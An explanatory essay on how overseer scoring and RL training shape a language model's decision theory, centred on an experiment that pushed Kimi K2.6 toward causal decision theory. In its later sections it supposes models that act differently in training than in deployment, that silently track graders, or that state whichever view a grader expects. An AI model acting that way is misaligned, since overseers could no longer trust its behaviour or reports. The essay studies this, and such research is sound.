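So far, the reward has been a real result, such as money or minutes saved. A designer may instead appoint an *overseer*, a person or a piece of software that scores each action by how good it expects the consequences to be. Oesterheld calls an agent that tries to get the highest score *approval-directed*, an idea he takes from Christiano. The overseer's estimate brings a second decision theory into the system, because the overseer can use either of two formulas. If U is how good the outcome is by the designer's standards, a is the action and o is whatever the overseer observes, the score is

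- E[U | a, o] for an evidential overseer, and
- E[U | do(a), o] for a causal overseer.

The overseer knows everything the agent knows and may also have private information. The agent also predicts its score either evidentially or causally. Oesterheld considers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world, and does not address learning.

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the original prizes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and its overseer sees which boxes it takes but not how much money it gets. An evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer who thought beforehand that the million had a 50% chance of being in the box scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's score depends only on its action, not on what is in the boxes. Because the action causes the score, the agent picks the higher-scoring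 action whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory. It takes one box for an evidential overseer and two for a causal overseer.

If the overseer sees the money before giving a score, the overseer's decision theory no longer matters. An overseer who knows the agent received $1,001,000 doesn't need to estimate the payoff from the agent's choice, so either kind of overseer will give a score of 1,001,000. The agent then faces Newcomb's problem with points in place of dollars, so an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes two.

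| Agent | Overseer | Behaviour if the overseer scores only the action | Behaviour if the overseer has seen the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| EDT | CDT | CDT | EDT |
| CDT | EDT | EDT | CDT |
| CDT | CDT | CDT | CDT |

The right-hand column applies even if the overseer doesn't see the whole outcome, as long as, given the observations, neither learning the action nor intervening on it would change the overseer's estimate. The proof then uses the law of total expectation, which implies that you can't expect further evidence to move your estimate in a particular direction. An EDT agent therefore expects a score equal to its own estimate E[U | a], even though the overseer will know more than it does. The same law applies to the probabilities that result from an intervention, so a CDT agent expects a score of E[U | do(a)].

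A causal overseer who can't see the outcome must choose between accurate scores and what she regards as the right incentives. After learning that the agent took both boxes, she agrees with everyone else that it probably received only $1,000. Allowing for the chance that it received more, her best estimate of its winnings is $101,000. But if she gives scores on that basis, the agent will take one box next time, which she considers a mistake. To encourage two-boxing, she has to give a score of 501,000, which she knows is a poor estimate of what happened.

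Oesterheld treats the two columns as extremes and expects many real cases to fall between them. Suppose the overseer sees the money in a fraction f of cases, and the agent can't tell in advance which these will be. A CDT agent with an evidential overseer expects taking both boxes to earn 1,000 points more than taking one if the overseer sees the money, and 799,000 fewer if she doesn't, so it takes one box unless f is above 99.875%. An EDT agent with a causal overseer takes one box if f is above 0.125%. With these prizes, both agents take one box at almost every value of f, because the advantage of one box on the evidential calculation is 799 times the advantage of two boxes on the causal calculation.

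Suppose the learner in Newcomb's problem draws every action independently, but an evidential overseer scores each draw before anyone opens the boxes. If she believes that the predictor foresees the draw with 90% accuracy, she gives one-boxing a far higher score, so both Q-learning and REINFORCE learn to take one box. The independence premise still holds, and the average scores still measure the causal effect of each action on the score. But the score is an evidential estimate of the money, so the action that CDT recommends for maximising the score is the one that EDT recommends for maximising the money.

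What an overseer rewards depends partly on what she knows about the learner. If she knows its policy, and knows that the predictor reads only the policy, the learner's choice gives her no evidence about the opaque box, so she will reward two-boxing even if she uses an evidential formula. An evidential overseer who judges one action at a time, without knowing how often the learner takes it, is more likely to reward one-boxing.

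The same applies to a learner that plays the twin prisoner's dilemma against a copy with independent random numbers. If its reward is the payoff from the game, it learns to defect. If an evidential overseer sees only its move and assumes that the copy made the same one, she gives 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the learner learns to cooperate. Her scores for individual moves are sometimes wrong during training, since the copies don't always choose the same move. Once both copies always cooperate, her scores are accurate, and each copy earns 1 instead of 0.

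Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory should have her give her scores before she observes anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow down learning. If she looks at both the action and its results, he advises giving her and the agent the same decision theory.

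## Does such training change the decision theory a language model endorses?

The convergence theorems for Q-learning concern only actions. They leave open whether a language model that has learned to defect against its copy would also advise people to take both boxes, or say that CDT is the correct theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which one model moved towards CDT in both respects.

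### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect

Kimi K2.6 is a language model from Moonshot AI. The experimenters wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance of it with the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each post a price card before the gates open. Keeping the standard price counts as cooperating, and cutting it counts as defecting. The payoffs were those of the twin prisoner's dilemma used throughout, except that some prompts raised the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 10. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway.

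At each training step the model produced 16 *trajectories* (complete responses with their reasoning) for each prompt. Training converged after 70 steps, or 35,840 trajectories in all. The experimenters trained a small set of added weights (a "LoRA") and did not try to optimise the settings.

In a sample from the first step, the model works out that slashing the price scores more points whatever the other vendor does. It then reasons that an identical model reading an identical sheet will reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are 1 point each or 0 points each, and it holds its price. It also considers that different random seeds might make the other vendor independent, and that slashing might then be safer, but dismisses this. Kimi usually called such reasoning "superrationality", a term from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, and mentioned FDT and its relatives more often than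 EDT.

### Scoring each trajectory against its group

Training graded each of the 16 trajectories for a prompt by the average payoff its move would earn against the other 15, instead of pairing them to play. It then reinforced each trajectory by the difference between its grade and the group's average. This is a form of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that uses the group's average as its baseline.

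Suppose 90% of a very large group cooperates. Cooperating earns 0.8 and defecting earns 1.8, as before, so the group's average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9. Relative to that average, a cooperating trajectory has a score of −0.1 and a defecting one +0.9.

In a group of 16 the gap is a little wider, because no trajectory faces itself. If 14 cooperate and 2 defect, a cooperator meets 13 cooperators and 2 defectors and averages 11/15, or about 0.73. A defector meets 14 cooperators and 1 defector and averages 28/15, or about 1.87. More generally, let k of the n trajectories cooperate, and let T, R, P and S again stand for the four payoffs, from T for defecting against a cooperator down to S for cooperating against a defector. The Kimi note shows that a defector's total exceeds a cooperator's by

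k(T − R) + (R − P) + (n − k)(P − S).

No term can be negative in a prisoner's dilemma, so training on any mixed group favours defection. In a unanimous group all the relative scores are zero, so training changes nothing.

One reader asked whether subtracting the average grade makes "everyone cooperates" look the same as "everyone defects". It does, but because this baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action, raw grades would push the policy in the same direction on average, with more noise. Another reader thought the algorithm had gone badly wrong because the group's average grade fell during training. The reply was that the trained policy would do better than the original against any fixed opponent. A chess program's win rate against itself can also fall as it improves, if stronger players draw more often.

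Actual pairing would have made learning less stable. In a group of four, chance might pair the two cooperators with each other and the two defectors with each other, and that group would reinforce cooperation. The experimenters chose their scheme as the least resource-intensive reasonable way to reproduce the effect, and expected other schemes to change only the speed and stability of learning.

### What the model said afterwards

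The experimenters asked Kimi which decision theory was correct, taking 1,000 samples. It named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Its other answers mostly favoured FDT and UDT, and few favoured EDT as such.

They also used a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench, which Oesterheld and several co-authors released in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test *capability* and have objectively correct answers. For example, some ask what CDT would recommend in a given case. Random guessing gets 40% of the capability questions right. The other 130 test *attitudes*, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the questions to measure how similar two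 models are, quotes an attitude question about a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, in which the second copy doesn't see the first one's choice. It also quotes a capability question about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

Each answer to an attitude question may agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers had moved from EDT-only to CDT-only, 2 had moved the other way, and 1 had moved from neither to CDT-only. On net, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT moved to CDT-only.

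| Type of question | EDT-only to CDT-only | CDT-only to EDT-only |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | 3 | 0 |
| Predictor | 7 | 0 |
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 |
| Abstract | 3 | 2 |

A stag hunt is a game in which cooperating is the best move if the others cooperate too. Some of these changes could be sampling noise, since the same model may answer a question differently on two occasions. But noise alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, and a split of at least 24 to 2 towards CDT would then occur about once in 190,000 tries. Only three of the 24 changes towards CDT were on the game the model had trained on, so the change in its advice spread to other problems.

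On the abstract questions, three changes against two is no evidence of a shift, so the claim that Kimi came to favour CDT in abstract discussion depends mainly on the open-ended question about the correct theory. Some further support comes from a question that mentions a 2013 survey of LessWrong, an online forum where writers developed several rivals to CDT. The survey found one-boxing about nine times as popular as two-boxing, and the question asks whether, in light of this, the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of about 1,000 samples before training and 25.4% after. The benchmark results counted only the trained model's first answer, which happened to be EDT, so they show no change on this question.

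The model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the experimenters asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, it answered "yes" in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 after. But when they asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered "yes" in 0 of 20 samples both times. It tended to reason its way to the forum's view that cooperating is rational.

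This fits a doubt that one reader raised about all such tests. A language model can write as a follower of almost any decision theory, and it may give whichever answer the person asking seems to want. On that view, training changed how often the model answered a neutral question as a CDT follower would, and a mention of LessWrong was enough to bring back the other kind of answer. I would not call that a settled conviction, though few people have very settled views on Newcomb's problem either.

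The change doesn't seem to come from confusion about what the theories recommend. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and the drop was so small that the experimenters found it hard to distinguish from noise.

### Has the model learned CDT, or only that it defects?

In the text that language models learn from, writers who defend defection in the prisoner's dilemma often defend CDT too. A model that has become much more likely to defect might therefore name CDT because of this association, even if it is no more inclined than before to reason about causes. A reader who generally prefers FDT suggested this under the Kimi note, and added that FDT should probably recommend defecting in this set-up too.

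The scoring rule partly supports that last point. If a fraction c of a large group cooperates, a cooperator's relative score is c − 1, which is at most zero, and a defector's is c, which is at least zero. An EDT agent that knew this rule and wanted a high relative score could never do better by cooperating, however uncertain it was about its own policy. FDT gives no reason to cooperate either, because if everyone in the group makes the same move, everyone scores zero. So given the true scoring rule, none of the three theories favours cooperation.

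The prompts, however, described ordinary payoffs and did not mention the group. Going by the prompt, a model that expects its copy to match it has a reason to cooperate, and training penalises it for doing so. Another reader proposed a useful test, which is to repeat the experiment with the scoring fully explained in the prompt. EDT reasoning would then also lead to defection, so training would no longer penalise it. If the model still moved from EDT to CDT, that would suggest that the association between CDT and defection caused the move.

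The pattern of changed answers doesn't settle whether training changed the decision theory the model endorses. Seven of them involved predictors, and taking two boxes is not literally defection, which counts against the model merely having learned to choose whatever looks selfish. But writers on decision theory group two-boxing with defection and with CDT, so the model could have moved from defection to two-boxing by association.

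The association may itself be the mechanism. One participant suggested that fine-tuning works somewhat like Bayesian updating. Reinforcing defection would act like evidence about the sort of author whose text the model is producing, and an author who defects against an exact copy probably follows CDT. If so, the experimenters' result stands, but its strength depends on the model's pretraining text. A model whose pretraining text defended defection only on grounds other than CDT might change in some other direction.

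Training on *Parfit's hitchhiker* could help separate the explanations. A driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him in town. Once they arrive, CDT and ordinary EDT both recommend keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying. If the driver predicts by reading the policy, standard algorithms learn not to pay, for the same reason that they learn to two-box. One participant predicted that such training would increase sympathy for CDT, and it might well do so at the expense of FDT. But if the model also moved from EDT to CDT, the reward could not explain that shift, because both theories recommend the reinforced action.

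### What reward can select

Reward depends on a line of reasoning only through the action it leads to. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, with a large group and the standard payoffs, the average relative score of a line of reasoning is the proportion of the time it ends in defection minus the proportion of the whole group that defects. The table gives examples for a group in which 10% defect.

| Line of reasoning | How often it ends in defection | Average relative score |
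|---|---|---|
| "My choice can't affect my copy's." | 100% | +0.9 |
| "I know how often I cooperate, so this choice tells me nothing about my copy." | 100% | +0.9 |
| "My score will be relative to the group's." | 100% | +0.9 |
| An argument that wavers between the two moves | 30% | +0.2 |
| "My copy will do whatever I do." | 0% | −0.1 |

The second argument belongs to an EDT agent that is confident about its own policy, and it gets the same score as the CDT argument above. The variance rule from an earlier section gives the amount of uncertainty at which such an agent would start to cooperate. Any difference in how fast the two arguments become more common during training depends on how often the model already produced them and how easily its weights can change to produce more. Kimi's sample from the first step begins with the dominance argument before mentioning copies, so that argument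 may have been more common when training began.

The penalised reasoning also included a false factual claim. In the sample, the model argues that the two vendors' outputs will match because both vendors are deterministic. In training, the outputs could differ because the model sampled each trajectory independently. After being penalised, a model could drop this claim but keep the rest of its view. It would then defect in training, but still believe that one should act on the evidence one's choice provides, and cooperate with a copy whose moves did match its own.

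In most training tasks, CDT and EDT recommend the same action. If a model has to prove a theorem or fix a bug, both recommend giving the answer most likely to be right. Reward on such tasks can improve the model's answers, but it doesn't favour one theory over the other, however many tasks there are.

A shared reward can have a similar effect in a game between copies. Suppose each copy's reward is the sum of both copies' payoffs. Cooperating lowers the learner's own payoff by 1 and raises its copy's by 2, so it raises the sum by 1 whatever the copy does, and CDT recommends it too. In the discussion of the Kimi note, one participant expected training that rewards cooperation between copies to push models away from CDT, in the same way that Kimi's training pushed it towards CDT. That could happen if the prompt listed individual payoffs, because a model that applied CDT to those payoffs would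 defect and lose reward. If the prompt described the shared reward accurately, a CDT reasoner would cooperate from the start, and training would have nothing to correct.

Training also can't reward or penalise a model's beliefs about situations outside training unless those beliefs affect what it does in training. A model could believe that its acts are evidence about what its copies do in deployment but not in training. This view has some justification, because training samples are drawn independently from one policy, whereas deployed copies may use deterministic decoding and always give the same answer. Such a model would defect throughout training and earn +0.9 in the example, just like a follower of CDT, and then cooperate with its copies in deployment.

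Such a model would need to tell training from deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 suggests that this is plausible. In some coding environments, tools for interpreting a related model's internal activations showed signs that it was representing that a grader would score its work, usually without mentioning this in its text. Anthropic warns that the tools' descriptions can be unreliable. Recognising a grader also wouldn't be enough for the split view, since the model would have to change its view of its copies as a result.

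The Kimi note reports a conjecture from the 2024 DTBench paper that language models trained in such settings might come to behave broadly as CDT recommends. Mallen's argument implies the same about reward-seeking models. Even if these models do behave that way, a model that chooses its words to earn reward would presumably say it endorses whichever theory it expected a grader to like.

### Stronger models lean away from CDT

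On the DTBench questions, newer and more heavily trained models favour EDT, the opposite of what one might expect if ordinary training pushed language models towards CDT. According to Anthropic, the 2024 study found that models which did better on the capability questions also chose EDT's answer more often on the attitude questions. Anthropic reproduced this with its own recent models in June 2026, and found that capability scores and the share of EDT answers also rose when a model spent more computation on each question. The capability questions have since become nearly too easy to separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly.

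A model described as favouring EDT may be following FDT, because the labels cover only EDT and CDT, and FDT agrees with EDT on most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. The model chose what it took to be FDT's answer in 100 of them: all 90 in which it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and 10 of the 12 in which it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly for the correct theory, each named FDT in all 100 samples.

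One of the 12 transcripts shows how hard such answers are to interpret. In a version of XOR blackmail with a corporate scandal in place of the termites, Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT and CDT recommend. But its reasoning also identified the paper that the problem came from, recalled that the paper argues for refusing, and noted that "The expected answer" was no. It may have been reporting its own view or giving the answer it thought was expected. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested could explain part of the result, and that it had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on these questions.

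Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, fits the FDT description less well. Cooper examined the 17 questions on which it did not fully agree with EDT, after setting aside those that test something besides a preference between theories. In 13 of them she judged that FDT gives the same answer as EDT, so the model was departing from both. FDT and ordinary EDT give different answers in two others, and in a third they differ only because the question mentions EDT by name. She found the remaining one unclear. In one of the questions she set aside, an AI assistant notices that a learning program will make an agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, though someone who rejects CDT could easily agree with it.

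These preferences most likely come from the text the models were trained on. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* informally checked the major models and found that they all favoured one-boxing. It suggests that people who write about decision theory online may favour that answer, and that models have learned it from their writing. This would not explain why more capable models agree with EDT more often, unless they are also better at applying what they learned from such text, or their developers train them on more of it.

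Readers of the Kimi experiment disagreed about how to reconcile it with this trend. One argued that either companies' training doesn't reward CDT behaviour, or the effect on Kimi doesn't appear in other models, or models are learning to misreport the theory they act on. He wanted a benchmark of what models do in real decisions, to compare with what they say. A participant who had helped develop DTBench thought the first explanation was enough, since companies probably don't yet do much training of the relevant kind. That seems at least partly right to me. All of Kimi's 35,840 trajectories were twin prisoner's dilemmas, where the theories disagree, but they rarely disagree about tasks such as writing working code.

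The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They tested it in a very simplified environment, which they designed partly to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of how large it would be in the training of commercial models. They think it very unlikely that companies will use prompts that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. More general multi-agent training might exert a weaker and noisier pressure, but there could be far more of that training. Developers might also be able to override the effect easily by training for the attitudes they want.

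They propose that one team build a more realistic training process that induces sympathy for CDT, while a second team tries to prevent that sympathy. One method to test is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to carry it over to other prompts. They expect the risk to remain hard to estimate. Success in realistic environments may depend little on CDT-style reasoning, but more capable models may be quicker to detect when a task has the structure of a twin prisoner's dilemma.
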